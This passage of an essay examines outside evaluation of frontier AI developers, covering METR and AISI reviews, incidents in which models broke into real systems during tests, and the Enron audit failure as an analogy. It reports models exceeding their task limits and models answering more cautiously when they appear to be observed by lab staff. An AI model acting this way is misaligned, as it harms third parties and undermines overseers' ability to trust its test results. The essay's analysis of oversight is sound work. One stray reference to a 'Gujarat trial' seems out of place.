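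Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three other cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It described changes it had made over the previous month and planned an independent review by METR. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

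So government testing by AISI contributed to repairs and a delay, but it wasn't the only cause. Anthropic was also responding to other incidents, and it had already described both faults in earlier system cards. The test seems to have made a known tendency urgent by showing how it could affect strangers. Public evidence doesn't yet show whether the new training removes the tendency, which is a question for the third step.

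Preparing for a review can also reveal problems before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic found its first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 records of tests. The search missed one set of records, and staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that set contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A count of METR's published findings would not capture this effect.

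All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected those tests to the open internet. Outside evaluators can also cause harm, so a developer needs to check the evaluators' test environments as carefully as its own.

### Advice that OpenAI declined

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Because published weights can't be taken back, the company first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, to criticise the method. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations, declined others, and published its reasons.

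The experts and OpenAI disagreed about how to run the tests, which is a milder disagreement than one over whether to release the model. A company may also be right to reject advice, since outside experts can ask for a test that would take months and change nothing. OpenAI handled the disagreement well by publishing its reasons, which let other researchers judge them. It is more worrying when a company rejects advice and nobody outside hears of it, but such cases are hard to document.

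### How much reviewing the field can do

The four METR reviews described above all concern one developer. METR also took part in the inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and has six people working inside Anthropic. If METR lost its best staff or its access, a large share of the detailed outside scrutiny of frontier developers would stop.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. The same few outside groups recurred across developers, and developers funded some of the groups that tested their models. The mapping includes only what companies and evaluators disclose, so it may miss confidential work.

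Large assurance firms could supply many more people, but those people may not have the right expertise. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that standard, an accounting firm would need people who have trained frontier models, most of whom work for the developers. The standard seems about right for judging whether a test was any good, though it may be stricter than necessary for checking whether a company ran a test it had promised.

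Evaluation methods also become outdated. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom, so the estimate shows that the model is very capable but gives little idea of how capable. Evaluators have also had to change what they test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking them questions as a user would. Such a test can't show how an agent behaves over hours of unsupervised work.

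Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. They found that the models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but it means a company's own tests could make a model look slightly safer than it is for everyone else. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't.

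Cotra thinks people talk about "auditing" and "verifying" as if the science were more advanced than it is. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough for an outsider to prove false. More auditors wouldn't solve this. It would help more if companies published their evidence, so that many researchers could debate the methods instead of trusting one reviewer's judgment.

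The White House commitment will soon test the field's capacity, because each of its six signatories is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan named no auditors on 6 December, and none of the companies appears to have announced one for this purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably appoint a group they already work with, but the others have a few weeks to find one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also leaves room for a conflict of interest, because a developer could hire a firm to review controls that the firm had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does not rule this conflict out.

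### Reputation and the collapse of Enron

If nobody sets rules for auditors, concern for their reputations might still keep them honest. The argument is that an auditor's business depends on trust, and it would lose every client if it were caught lying, so no sensible auditor would risk its reputation to please one client.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had this incentive. It had audited the energy company Enron for about 16 years when Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's accounts had hidden its debts and inflated its profits for years. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. The total was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the argument from reputation, Andersen should have refused to approve the accounts.

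The argument is flawed because a firm doesn't make decisions as a single person. Enron was an enormous client for Andersen's Houston office and the partner in charge of the account, and losing it would have hurt them immediately. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Andersen's auditors had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and several of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen.

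Andersen's reputation eventually suffered, but the threat of ruin hadn't stopped the firm from approving Enron's accounts. Its staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. It soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell when news of the shredding came out, which suggests that investors valued an honest auditor. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree later attributed much of that fall to unrelated news.

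Reputation is likely to work even less well in AI. An accounting fraud usually comes to light when the money runs out, but an evaluator who wrongly calls a catastrophic risk low will probably never be caught, because catastrophes are rare even when the risk is too high. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a lenient evaluator reports 0.1 percent, there is a 95 percent chance that five years will pass without one, leaving the lenient evaluator with the same record as an honest one.

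Many AI evaluators are nonprofits, and some take no fee from developers, so they are less tempted than Andersen was to go easy on the companies they review. AISI even disclosed an incident that reflected badly on its own test setup. But evaluators still depend on developers for access. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed accountants' independence rules, which would generally bar someone from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Congress tightened those rules after Enron because it no longer trusted reputation to keep auditors honest, and the Gujarat trial later supported that view.

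### Borrowed credibility

Critics object that outside review can make a company look safer without making it safer. A headline that METR affirms the risk is low is valuable to a developer, even if most of the review criticises the developer's evidence. Desai worries that customers will mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Some critics add that testing reverses the burden of proof, because evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe.

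False confidence could cancel out the benefit of a review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review leads to fixes that make each use of a model 10 percent less likely to cause serious harm. If the publicity persuades customers to use the model 20 percent more often for sensitive work, the total risk from that work rises by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Nobody has measured whether this happens with AI. The danger is greatest when a review ends in a single reassuring word, and reviewers can reduce it by stating in the first paragraph what their conclusion depends on.

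Defenders of review reply that a finding creates a record even if the company ignores it. A board member who has read METR's doubts about monitoring can ask what the company has done about them, and can't later claim ignorance. A court can use the same document to decide whether an executive was careless, and a regulator can use it to decide what to inspect.

Readers can also use the record to correct a company's own account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among criticisms of Anthropic its letter to Congress, which blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Readers could already compare the letter with Anthropic's post of 31 August, which named two alignment faults, and with AISI's report. A misconfiguration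 can't explain what AISI reported, because AISI had turned on the internet access on purpose.

This is a good reply, though Enron shows its limits. Bass's objections were on file, and an Enron vice president, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chairman in writing months before the bankruptcy. Those documents helped Congress and prosecutors afterwards, but they didn't save the employees' pensions. When the harm could be catastrophic, recording warnings is a poor substitute for acting on them. A record is more useful for near misses like AISI's nine runs, if someone with the power to intervene reads it in time. The European Commission has at least started asking companies about such incidents.
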